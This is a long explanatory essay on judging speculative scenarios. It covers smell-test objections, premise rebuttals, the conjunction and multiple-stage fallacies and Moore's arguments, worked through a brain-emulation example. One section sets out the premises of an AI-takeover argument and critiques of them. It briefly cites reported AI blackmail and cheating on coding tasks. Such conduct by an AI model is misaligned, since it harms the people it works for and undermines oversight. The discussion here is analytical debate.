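# Smell-test objections and rebuttals of premises: how to judge a speculative scenario that sounds absurd

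## Two kinds of objection to a speculative scenario

A speculative scenario is a description of future events that someone claims will or may happen. Many such scenarios strike newcomers as absurd, and people who reject them tend to object in one of two ways. A *smell-test objection* points to how implausible the scenario's conclusion seems, without naming a false premise. A *premise rebuttal* gives a reason to doubt one of the scenario's premises or a step in its reasoning. The two objections prove different things and call for different replies, but people often mistake one for the other.

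Suppose a speaker tells an audience that by 2150 software copies of human brains will do much of the world's paid work, and lists four claims from which this follows. One critic says, "That is absurd." Another says, "Your third premise is false. You would have to record the chemistry of every connection in a brain, and nobody has any idea how to build an instrument that can do that." The speaker can respond to the second critic by discussing how such an instrument might be built. It is much less clear what would satisfy the first critic, or which of the four claims that critic thinks is wrong.

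### The brain-copy scenario

The speaker's scenario simplifies one from the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a world dominated by brain emulations, or "ems". Someone scans a human brain, runs a model with the same connections on a fast computer, trains the result to do a job and copies it a million times. Hanson expects ems to displace humans in most jobs once they are cheap to make, "within perhaps a century", and thinks the world economy may then double every few weeks.

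In *The Age of Em*, a talk with the same title as the book, Hanson lists three technologies that would have to become good enough before ems could exist: cheap, fast, parallel computers; scans that show in fine spatial and chemical detail which brain cells connect to which; and models of how each kind of cell takes in signals, changes state and sends signals out. He thinks this is plausible enough to be worth considering, but not obvious. He spends most of his effort working out what standard economics and other sciences imply about a world that already has ems. Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

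Without the details about the ems' cities, wages and marriages, the scenario is a short argument. *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives one definition of an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. This argument has four premises and concludes that software copies of human brains will do much of the paid work by 2150.

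| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Probability that it and all those above it are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A mind depends only on brain structure that people could copy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2. Computers become cheap enough to run the copies | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 3. Scientists manage to scan and model brains in enough detail in time | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 4. Employers then put the copies to work on a large scale by 2150 | 0.9 | 0.51 |

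The probabilities are invented for illustration and are not Hanson's. Each is the chance that a premise is true if the premises above it are true. The 0.9 for premise 4, for example, is the chance that copies go to work on a large scale in a world that already has the computers and the scans. Without scans, the chance would be roughly zero. Because the probabilities are conditional in this way, they can be multiplied, and 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.51. The speaker is therefore claiming slightly better than even odds that all four premises are true, and most of the doubt is about premise 3.

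Neuroscientists would dispute these numbers, especially the 0.99. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists and asked how likely it is that a successful emulation could in theory be created from the structure of a preserved brain. The median answer was around 40%. The median was 41% when they were asked whether a well-preserved brain would still hold enough information to decode some of its long-term memories, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents may hold a view close to the median. The survey also gives the speaker some support, since the median guess for the first human emulation was around 2125, which is within the deadline.

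Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, asked 2,657 neuroscientists broader questions. About 64% agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain. Only about 35% agreed that a human being is a set of functions that could run on different physical substrates, which is closer to what the speaker needs. Neither survey is conclusive. Fewer than one in eight of the people invited to the memory survey replied, even in its more responsive group, and barely one in seventy of those invited to the other did. The share of people who agree with a claim is also not the probability that it is true, and the 40% figure relates partly to premise 1 and partly to premise 3. Still, a critic could use the 40% figure to challenge the 0.99. Replacing 0.99 with 0.4 and keeping the other numbers the same lowers the product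 from 0.51 to about 0.21.

### Validity, and two ways to use one argument

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. A valid argument can still have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that every toaster is made of gold and anything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. An argument can also be invalid even though its premises and conclusion are all true. During John Paul II's lifetime, it was true that all popes resided at the Vatican, that he resided there, and that he was a pope. But the first two claims don't prove the third, because the same reasoning would imply that everyone else living there was a pope. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true.

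The premises of an argument about the future usually make its conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. In the brain-copy case, premise 4 closes this gap. It amounts to the claim that if the first three premises are true, copies will do much of the paid work by 2150. With premise 4 included, the conclusion follows strictly, and the uncertainty in the reasoning is now stated as that premise's probability, 0.9, which a critic can see and dispute.

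Two patterns of inference matter for everything that follows, and both are valid:

- *Modus ponens*: if A, then B. A is true. Therefore B is true.
- *Modus tollens*: if A, then B. B is false. Therefore A is false.

Since the argument is valid, the speaker and the listener can agree that if all four premises are true, so is the conclusion about 2150. The speaker believes the premises and infers by modus ponens that the copies are coming. A listener who is sure that the copies are not coming can infer by modus tollens that at least one premise is false, a reply philosophers call a Moorean shift. Both inferences are valid. Gwern's essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* compares logic to a set of pipes, which can move water but cannot create it. Deciding between the speaker and the listener requires information from outside the argument.

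### Countering and invalidating

The computer scientist Gary Drescher drew the distinction behind these two objections in a passage of his book *Good and Real* that Gwern quotes at length. Drescher was writing about paradoxes, in which two seemingly airtight arguments lead to conclusions that cannot both be true. He compares this to adding up a table of numbers by rows, then by columns, and getting different totals. You know that at least one of the sums contains a mistake, but you don't yet know where it is.

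Drescher uses *counter* to mean giving another argument that establishes the opposite conclusion, and *invalidate* to mean showing that one of the argument's steps does not follow or that one of its premises is false. (Logicians call an argument "invalid" only when its steps do not follow.) Drescher holds that a firm rebuttal of an argument with a false conclusion needs both.

Invalidating is not enough because it removes one reason for believing the conclusion, which may be true for some other reason. In *Justification and Defeat*, the epistemologist John Pollock makes the same point about perception, using the example of an object that looks red. If you learn that red lights are shining on it, and that such lights can make things look red when they are not, you should stop inferring that it is red, but you have no reason to think that it isn't. Pollock calls this information an *undercutting*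 defeater, as opposed to a *rebutting* defeater, which would be a reason to believe that the object is some other colour.

A critic could refute Premise 1 of the brain-copy argument without refuting its conclusion. Suppose the critic proves that conscious experience depends on living tissue, so that no software copy could have it. Premise 1 is then false, at least if having a mind includes having experiences. But an emulation, as Hanson describes it, only needs the same input-output behaviour as the original brain, and in his talk he explicitly leaves aside whether it would be conscious. An unconscious emulation that did the accounts as well as the accountant could still take the accountant's job.

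Premise 3 is different. If it is false, the conclusion is false too, because without scans and models there are no copies to employ. But a critic can show that premise 3 is unsupported without showing that it is false. Showing that one proposed scanner will not work removes one reason to believe the premise, but another method might still work by 2150. The critic in the audience, who complained that nobody has any idea how to build the instrument, has so far shown only that the speaker's 0.6 needs better support.

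Countering has the opposite gap, because it can leave the scenario's premises unexamined. Hanson's scenario includes an economy that doubles about once a month, and a critic might argue that the scenario is false because no economy has ever grown at anything like that rate. This is a real counterargument, but Hanson's talk also contains a reply to it. On his figures, the forager economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years, the farming economy every thousand years and the industrial economy every fifteen, so one more jump of that kind would continue the pattern. The critic can answer that three eras make a very short series, and Hanson can answer that it is the only series there is, but neither has examined the premise that brains can be scanned. Drescher warns of such circular exchanges, in which each side mistakes its own counterargument for an adequate rebuttal of the other's.

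A critic who wins the exchange about growth has only countered the argument and still has to explain where it goes wrong. Because the argument is valid, if its conclusion is false, at least one of its premises is false.

What a critic needs to show depends on what the critic claims. Invalidating the argument is enough to justify saying "you have given me no good reason to believe this", but it does not support the claim that "this will not happen". Drescher's demand for both is right for a critic who wants to end the dispute, but it seems too strict for a listener who only wants to know whether to be persuaded.

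### Telling the objections apart

A premise rebuttal is an attempt to invalidate an argument, while a smell-test objection seems to be an attempt to counter it, usually without a counterargument. Walton (2009), in *Objections, Rebuttals and Refutations*, reports the common textbook view that there are only three ways to attack an argument: argue that a premise is false or poorly supported, argue that the conclusion does not follow, or bring a counterargument to show that the conclusion is false. Walton allows that questioning the conclusion may be enough against a weak argument, but against one with some strength the critic needs a second, stronger argument. So whether "that is absurd" is an adequate reply depends partly on how good the speaker's case was.

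The word "absurd" makes the missing part hard to notice because it has several meanings. Nicholas Rescher's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates three: a self-contradiction, a falsehood, and a mere implausibility or anomaly. Mathematicians use the first in proofs. Suppose that some nonzero number x can be divided by zero to give a definite quantity Q. Then x equals zero times Q, which is zero. This contradicts the assumption that x is not zero, so no such Q can exist. The critic of brain copies has found no contradiction, and cannot point to a known falsehood because 2150 has not happened yet. The critic can claim only that the scenario is implausible, which may count for a good deal but does not have the force of a proof.

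The wording of an objection is a poor guide to its kind. "Nobody will ever scan a brain" names a premise but gives no reason, so it is a smell test aimed at premise 3. "Ridiculous, the computers would cost more than the workers" sounds like a smell test but is a rebuttal of premise 2. A critic who says that such forecasts have a dismal record is taking the outside view, which judges a claim by how similar claims have fared, while the inside view looks at the content of the argument. This critic has begun to supply the counterargument that a bare smell test lacks. "The speaker reads too much science fiction" belongs to a third kind, objections to the arguer. The logician Trudy Govier, whose classification Walton describes, separates these from objections to the conclusion and to the argument.

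Some critics distinguish the two kinds of objection themselves. In a 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book, the economist Bryan Caplan made clear that he did not believe in the technology, but said he could have suspended that disbelief if Hanson had reasoned rigorously about its consequences. He thought Hanson had not, and listed the weaknesses he saw in the reasoning. Evidence about brain scanners, however good, would therefore not answer his review.

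| | Smell-test objection | Premise rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| What the critic claims | The conclusion is too implausible to believe | A particular premise is false or unsupported, or a particular step does not follow |
| What the critic leaves unsaid | Which premise is false, and why | Whether the conclusion is false, or might be true for another reason |
| What would answer it | Evidence that the conclusion is less implausible than it seems, or support for the premises that is strong enough to outweigh the disbelief | Better evidence for the premise, a repair to the step, or a route to the conclusion that does without it |

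## Turning a story about the future into premises

Most people meet a speculative scenario as a story, but a critic can rebut a premise only after someone has stated it. A reader can extract an argument like the four-premise one about brain copies by checking, for each claim in the story, whether the conclusion would still follow without it. The argument needs the brain scanners but not the ems' marriages. It also doesn't need an economy that doubles every few weeks, because copies could do much of the paid work in an economy that grows no faster than today's.

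Dropping a claim from a story never makes the story less probable, and usually makes it more probable. Suppose there is a 0.51 chance that copies do much of the work by 2150 and, if they do, a 0.3 chance that the economy also doubles every month. (These numbers are invented, like the others in the example.) The probability of both is then 0.51 × 0.3 ≈ 0.15. The second factor cannot be more than 1, so a pair of claims cannot be more probable than either claim alone. Yet readers often find a story more believable when it has more in it.

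### Why detail makes a story feel likely

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a 31-year-old woman called Linda, who had majored in philosophy, worried about discrimination as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. They think people judge how well each description fits Linda and report the fit as a probability.

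Training helped somewhat. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on a version with rating scales. Among undergraduates, the rate fell to 56% when they were offered a hypothetical $10 bet on one of the two statements, perhaps because a bet makes people think about the cases in which one statement would win and the other would not.

Stories about the future usually rely more on causes than on resemblance, and causes have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer cannot be right, but 58% chose it. When the second answer instead paired Mr. F.'s heart attack with an unrelated Mr. G. being over 55, the share fell to 29%. Mr. F.'s age helps explain his heart attack, and the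 explanation seems to make the combination more believable.

They then tested forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the chances of several events in 1983. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of whom were professional analysts and many of whom used scenarios in their work. For each question, one group saw only an outcome and another saw the same outcome with a possible cause.

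| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged it | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption drops by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

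(The percentages are geometric means. The first question also widened the place from California to the whole of North America when it left out the earthquake, which should have raised the estimate.)

The forecasters judged an invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break to be more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first judgment raises the second. A listener who hears about brain copies could make a similar mistake. Premise 4, that employers would hire cheap, skilled copies if they could get them, has an estimated probability of 0.9. The listener could easily assign something near 0.9 to the whole scenario, although the premises' probabilities multiply to 0.51.

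No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted themselves, though, since each saw only one version. Those who read about Poland may have been reminded of a real danger that the others had overlooked. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes the good objection that a higher estimate for the detailed version does not show which estimate is wrong. So it would be a mistake to mark down every detailed scenario by a fixed amount. It is better to estimate the bare outcome again with Poland in mind. The new figure might be above 0.14%, and it has to be at least as high as the figure for the detailed version.

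The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a broader objection. He argues that many such biases disappear when the questions are about frequencies ("how many out of 100?") instead of probabilities, as Collins reports in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. That may be right about the bank teller question, but it helps less with the year 2150, which will happen only once. We could ask how many out of 100 comparable forecasts have come true, but we would then have to decide which forecasts are comparable.

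### Listing the ways it could happen

A storyteller can also make a conclusion more believable by listing several ways to reach it. Tversky and Koehler (1994) found in *Support Theory* that *unpacking* a hypothesis, or spelling out what it includes, leads people to give it a higher probability. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. Unpacking the alternatives to a hypothesis makes the hypothesis seem less likely.

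The list might work as a hint if people assume that an experimenter who mentions cancer has a reason to. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit gives no hint about family size, but the average estimates for the digits still added up to more than 100%.

Both sides in the brain-copy dispute can use this effect. The speaker can say that scientists might scan a brain by slicing it and imaging the slices with an electron microscope, by swelling the tissue until an ordinary microscope is enough, by X-ray, or by some method nobody has thought of. Premise 3 then sounds more likely than when it read "scientists manage to scan brains". The critic can likewise list ways to fail, such as wars, budget cuts, legal bans and some chemical detail that no instrument picks up.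 Neither list adds evidence unless it includes something new to the listener. The effect has exceptions. Support theory implies that when people judge only a claim and its opposite, the two probabilities add up to 1, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 1.

Imagining a future in detail can make it seem more likely, even to experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future, a method planners often recommend as a cure for narrow thinking. The specialists ended up giving mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to more than 1. The effect was stronger in the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and were generally the better forecasters, than in the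 hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribed, and hedgehogs by 19%. The same openness that helps forecasters learn from real events may hurt their judgment of imagined ones.

One simple check is to add up the probabilities someone gives to mutually exclusive futures. If four of them total 1.4, at least one is too high. Dividing each by 1.4 brings the total down to 1, but this assumes that every figure was inflated in the same proportion. It is better to go back and ask which futures were rated too high because they were well described. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were good for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate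 probabilities.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Setting out premises and multiplying their probabilities is the obvious remedy, but it can also mislead, usually in the critic's favour. Suppose a critic says that the speaker's premise 3, rated at 0.6, leaves out much of what would have to happen, and splits it into five steps. Each step sounds difficult but achievable, so the critic gives each a probability of 0.8.

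| Step toward scanning and modelling brains in time | How likely it feels | Estimate if the steps above have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve a whole brain without losing the fine structure | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Take images of all of it in enough detail | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Trace the connections in the images | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Work out the chemistry of each connection | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Model each kind of cell accurately enough | 0.8 | 0.92 |
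| All five | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The 0.8s multiply to 0.33, and the probability of all four premises falls from 0.51 to 0.28, even though nobody has learned anything about brains. If the critic had thought of ten steps at 0.8 each, premise 3 would have come out at 0.11.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He gives three causes, in a passage that *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes and then disputes. When people multiply probabilities, they don't assume at each stage that the earlier stages succeeded. They forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. And they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will bring any estimate close to zero. This will tempt a critic who wants a low estimate to add stages.

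Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver's article about "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", written during the race for the 2016 Republican nomination. Six stages at even odds multiply to less than 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky argues that a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than the one the forecaster first had in mind, so the later stages should get much higher probabilities. He thinks people revise their view of the candidate far less when they imagine that he has won than when they watch him win.

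The last column of the table makes that adjustment for the brain scanners. If laboratories have already imaged an entire human brain in enough detail, somebody has spent a fortune on the project and computers have probably improved a great deal, so tracing the connections looks very likely to succeed, at 0.95. The five steps have to average about 0.9 for their product to match the original 0.6, and the numbers in the last column were chosen to do so. A critic who thinks carefully about each step might get 0.45 for the whole scenario instead. The critic should then ask whether 0.6 was too generous, because there is no more reason to trust an estimate of the whole than one built from its parts.

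If a step can succeed by more than one route, its probability should include all of them. Suppose scientists have a 0.8 chance of measuring the chemistry of each connection directly and, if that fails, a 0.5 chance of inferring it well enough from the connection's shape. The step then has a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the other four steps stay at 0.8, the probability of premise 3 rises from 0.33 to 0.37.

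Yudkowsky also called a post by jefftk an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work for jefftk. He replied that his probabilities were conditional. For example, he had thought it unlikely that running him as a simulation would be too expensive, because a society able to get that far would very likely have cheap computers. He had also considered physical revival and put its chance below 0.1%. He admitted that an earlier version of his model had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

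He also defends multiplying stages more generally. Businesses estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website and then buying something, by multiplying the rates for each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final rate. But a business can usually count how many people take each step, while nobody has counted how many civilisations get from imaging a brain to modelling one. The comparison therefore supports multiplying the stages but doesn't show whether an invented rate such as 0.8 is accurate.

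Long chains are fragile, and jefftk's side is clearly right on that point. If each of ten steps has a 0.9 chance of succeeding given that all the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten succeed is only 0.35. Accusing the critic of a fallacy doesn't change that figure. To justify a higher one, a speaker whose scenario needs all ten steps has to name another route, or explain why success at the early steps would make the later ones close to certain.

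A speaker can also make an outcome seem too likely by listing many routes to it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy. If ten independent routes lead to an outcome and each has a 5% chance, the outcome has about a 40% chance. If each route really has a 2% chance, the outcome has about an 18% chance. Hardly anyone can intuitively tell 2% from 5%, and people who dislike small numbers will round up. The remedy, as with a long chain, is to estimate the whole before looking at the parts, then estimate the parts, and if the two disagree, to find out why before choosing between them.

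### When nobody has listed the premises

In the brain-copy example the speaker kindly supplied a list. Often there isn't one. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, made this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. In their essay, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that the book does not lay out its premises cleanly and relies on parables and analogies, which makes it hard to answer. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a fictional story, and one of the book's three parts is a story about an AI named Sable. (They are not neutral readers. Their essay begins by noting that their critics think their work will destroy the world.)

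The complaint is fair about the presentation, but it does not show that there is no argument to find. The most detailed answer comes from S.K., a LessWrong user, and not from the book's authors. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, condenses the book chapter by chapter. Put as premises, the main claims are roughly these:

1. Machines can become better than humans at steering the world toward their goals.
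2. Training gives an AI goals that match, at best, what its training rewarded, and not what its developers intended.
3. Those goals will not fit with human flourishing, so the AI will come into conflict with humanity.
4. The AI will win.
5. Developers cannot find and fix the problem beforehand by testing weaker systems.

The Sable story is not on the list. On S.K.'s reading, it illustrates premise 4 by exploring one way a superintelligent AI might defeat humanity, and the AI could choose another. A critic who finds a hole in Sable's plan has therefore refuted only a detail. A reader who found the book convincing because of Sable should worry that the story made them too confident, since the same kind of vivid causal sequence raised the forecasters' estimates in Istanbul.

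Barnett and colleagues dispute particular premises on the list. Against premise 2, they argue that the book's comparison with evolution fails. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds far less information than the brain, whereas standard training adjusts every parameter of an AI model directly. Against premise 5, they argue that AI systems will pass through a long intermediate stage in which they can sometimes resist control but cannot take over the world, and that developers will observe and correct problems during that stage. These are premise rebuttals, and replies to them can be equally specific. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay answered the first rebuttal by saying that developers adjust all those parameters through a simple rule, which would itself fit easily into a genome.

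Another exchange in the same comments is about how far a reader may improve an argument while extracting it. One commenter thought the book's emphasis on *alien* preferences was a distraction, because a powerful AI would be dangerous if its preferences merely differed from what humans collectively want. Someone replied that this may be a better argument but is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's. Both seem right, and which version to use depends on the purpose. A reviewer of the book should judge the premises Yudkowsky and Soares would accept, while someone who wants to know whether the scenario will happen should judge the strongest set of premises available, without crediting or blaming Yudkowsky and Soares for the result.

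The essay also complains that the theory makes no testable predictions about today's systems, and listing the premises does not settle this. The disagreement is partly about what premise 3 means. Yudkowsky and Soares gave six examples of bad behaviour by AI models as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these are recognisably human failings, so the examples support the opposite theory. S.K. answers that hardly any ordinary human would have reacted as that chatbot did to a badly written instruction, and adds the case of a model that became obsessed with spirals. Both sides can claim the same evidence because "alien" is too vague to establish which behaviour would count against it. The premise needs more precise wording before anyone can properly deny it.

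### From "if" to "then"

The book's title is a conditional, and a person could accept it while thinking that nobody will ever build the machine. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that speculative writing often loses the distinction between supposing that something will happen and expecting it to. In "If and Then" (2007), a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, he objects to arguments that suppose a merely possible technology and conclude that its consequences demand attention now. These arguments come to treat a remote possibility as something that is on its way, without giving a reason for the change. Nordmann also thinks that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that ethicists who devote it to incredible futures have less for the problems that new technology is already causing.

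In the brain-copy case, the slide is "If we can copy brains, then copies will do our jobs, so we must decide now who will own them." Suppose the chance of a serious conflict over ownership is 0.9 if copies do much of the work. A listener may come away thinking that the chance of conflict is simply 0.9. The speaker's own figures support only 0.51 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46, and a critic who gives premise 3 a probability of 0.1 would say 0.08. In numerical terms, Nordmann's charge is that the slide omits the first factor, the probability that copies do much of the work.

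Rebecca Roache replied to this kind of criticism in "Ethics, Speculation, and Values" (2008). She rejects the idea that ethicists should avoid debating speculative scenarios to save their attention for real ones. Which problems deserve attention depends partly on what matters, and discussing unfamiliar cases can help to work that out.

Nordmann's point about reasoning still holds after this reply, but his advice about what to discuss is harder to defend. The conclusion of an argument has to reflect the probability of its "if", or the listener will be misled. But a probability of 0.08 is not a reason to stop discussing a scenario, since people insure their houses against fires much less likely than that. Whether a small chance deserves attention depends on how bad the outcome would be, how much preparation would help and what else the same effort could achieve, and we can't learn any of these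 from Nordmann's observation about grammar.

### A checklist for premises

A list of premises is ready to use when it passes three tests. The four premises of the brain-copy argument do not quite pass them as written.

- *Each premise about the future has a date.* "Computers become cheap enough to run the copies" could stay unfulfilled forever without being false. "By 2140, running a copy for an hour costs less than an hour of a skilled worker's wages" can fail, and it leaves ten years for employers to act. Premise 1, that a mind depends only on brain structure that people could copy, needs no date because it does not describe an event.
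- *A critic can deny each premise while accepting the ones above it, and can say what would count as evidence against it.* Premise 3 combines scanning brains with modelling them, and a neuroscientist might think the first feasible and the second hopeless. It is worth splitting for that reason, provided that the probability of modelling assumes successful scanning. Splitting it further is worthwhile only if somebody would answer the new parts differently.
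- *The premises are jointly sufficient, so that if all of them are true, the conclusion is true.* To test this, try to describe a future in which every premise holds and the conclusion fails. With only the first three premises this is easy: the copies exist and run cheaply, but governments forbid anyone to employ them. Premise 4 rules that future out.

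## What disbelief in the conclusion says about the premises

A listener who finds the conclusion of the brain-copy argument absurd has to doubt at least one of its four premises, even if the listener can't say which. The surer the listener is that the conclusion is false, the more they have to doubt the premises. How they should divide that doubt among the premises depends on how likely each one was to begin with and on why they reject the conclusion.

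### Moore, the finger and the pencil

The Moorean shift takes its name from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who defended common sense against philosophers who denied that there are material things, or that anyone knows about them. Moore (1922), in *Philosophical Studies*, answered them by pointing out a finger, which he and his audience knew was a finger. He challenged any philosopher to argue otherwise without relying on a premise far less certain than the claim under attack. The challenge covers arguments that Moore had never heard, so he could not have said which of their premises was false.

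He made the same move against a particular argument in "Four Forms of Scepticism", an essay in the same collection as Moore's *Proof of an External World* (1962). Bertrand Russell had claimed that nobody knows for certain that this is a pencil, or that another person is conscious. Moore traced the claim to four assumptions:

1. Nobody knows such things immediately.
2. They do not follow logically from anything that people do know immediately.
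3. If so, belief in them must rest on an analogical or inductive argument, which reasons from similar or past cases.
4. Nothing that rests on such an argument is certain knowledge.

Moore felt more certain that he knew it was a pencil than that any one of Russell's four premises was true, "let alone all four". He disbelieved Russell's conclusion but still looked for a bad premise. He thought the first three were true and disputed the fourth.

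Moore also knew how the shift differs from an attack on a premise, because he had once made his name with one. His 1903 paper "The Refutation of Idealism" attacks the claim that to exist is to be perceived, which he believed every argument for idealism needed. He warned readers that success would leave the idealists' conclusion, that reality is spiritual, exactly as open as before. He even said that he devoutly hoped it was true. (By 1922 he thought the paper "very confused", but reprinted it because other philosophers kept referring to it.)

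### The hands, and a problem Moore could not solve

Moore's most famous argument comes from a 1939 lecture. He held up one hand and then the other, said "here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that two hands existed and therefore external things did. Gwern and many others treat this as the original Moorean shift. The pencil is a better example, because in the lecture Moore was reasoning forward, from the hands to the external world. Doulas (2026) also argues, in *Moore's Fourth Condition*, that Moore's target was a kind of idealism rather than radical scepticism.

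The lecture is still useful here because Moore left a difficulty out of it. He gave three conditions for a rigorous proof: the premise must differ from the conclusion, the speaker must know the premise, and the conclusion must follow. Readers have long complained that the proof is still circular, since anyone who doubts the external world will also doubt the hands. In the Cambridge archives, Doulas found notes for lectures that Moore gave in 1938–39, shortly before the famous one. In them, Moore considered a fourth condition, that knowledge of the premise must not depend on knowledge of the conclusion. He decided that this condition ruled out some good everyday proofs and still didn't explain what was wrong with the bad ones. He gave up on the matter, writing, "This question is what I can't answer."

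The shift has the same problem when someone uses it on a forecast. Suppose a listener says, "Copies will not be doing our jobs in 2150, so one of your premises is false, and I expect it is the one about scanning." If the listener rejects the conclusion only because they think nobody will manage to scan a brain, the reasoning is circular, and the absurdity of the conclusion adds nothing to their existing doubt about premise 3. The shift gives them a new reason to doubt the premise only if they have a separate reason to reject the conclusion, such as the poor record of earlier forecasts of the same kind.

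A listener can also reason in a circle by assigning premise 3 a lower probability because the conclusion seems absurd, then citing that low probability as proof that the conclusion is absurd, which counts the same doubt twice.

### Whether anyone can be that sure about 2150

Everything Moore claimed to know in this way was about the present or the past. The list of truisms in *A Defence of Common Sense* (1925) begins with the existence of his own living body, which was born at a certain time in the past. In the 1939 lecture he proved that two hands existed as he spoke, and then that two had existed a little earlier. He thought even judgments about things in plain view could be wrong, and gave the example of mistaking a distant pig for a sheep. Judgments about the year 2150 have even less to go on, since nobody has observed it.

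This does not rule out certainty about the future. Moore disagreed with Russell on this point and thought that a belief resting on induction could be certain knowledge. Some forecasts about 2150 are close to certain. For example, nobody will be running a perpetual-motion machine, because it would break the law of conservation of energy, which physicists have tested for well over a century.

A listener who rejects the brain-copy scenario can't appeal to anything like that. No known law of nature forbids scanning a brain. The neuroscientists who gave a median of about 40% for emulation from a preserved brain were doubtful, but their doubt was far weaker than Moore's certainty about his finger. Moore was also arguing against abstract claims about the nature of knowledge, which few people hold with much confidence. The listener has a hunch about the next century to weigh against claims such as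 premise 2, that computers will become cheap enough, which is supported by decades of falling prices. The same comparison could therefore easily favour the speaker.

Moore ended his reply to Russell by asking how anyone could decide which of two things it is rational to be more certain of. Thomas Kelly took up the question in "Moorean Facts and Belief Revision" (2005), which examines whether a sceptic could ever win such an argument. The term "Moorean fact" comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it for something we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it. Kelly's answer appeals to a policy of keeping a judgment about a particular case and giving up a general principle when the two conflict. "I know that this is a pencil" is about a particular case, and "nothing that rests on induction is certain" is a general principle, so under this policy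 one should side with Moore over Russell.

Other philosophers have challenged this. Pickavance (2011) argues in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)* that Kelly's critique of scepticism fails. Susanna Rinard attacks both the policy and Moore's comparison in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*. She starts from the widely shared view that science can overturn common sense. For example, physicists have persuaded people that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on how the observer is moving. But scientific arguments also rely on philosophical assumptions, such as a preference for simpler theories. If those assumptions are secure enough to help defeat common sense in physics, she argues, then a purely philosophical argument with equally secure premises could defeat it too.

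Neither side of this dispute gives much help to the listener who doubts the brain-copy scenario. Kelly's policy does not protect the belief that copies will not do much of the work by 2150, because that belief isn't a judgment about a case that anyone has in view. Three of the speaker's four premises are about technology and business, so it is mostly engineers who would have to change the listener's mind, and someone who agrees with Moore about philosophers can still let engineers do that. The listener's disbelief is better stated as a probability, say 0.05 for the conclusion, than as knowledge.

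### Lewis and the incredulous stare

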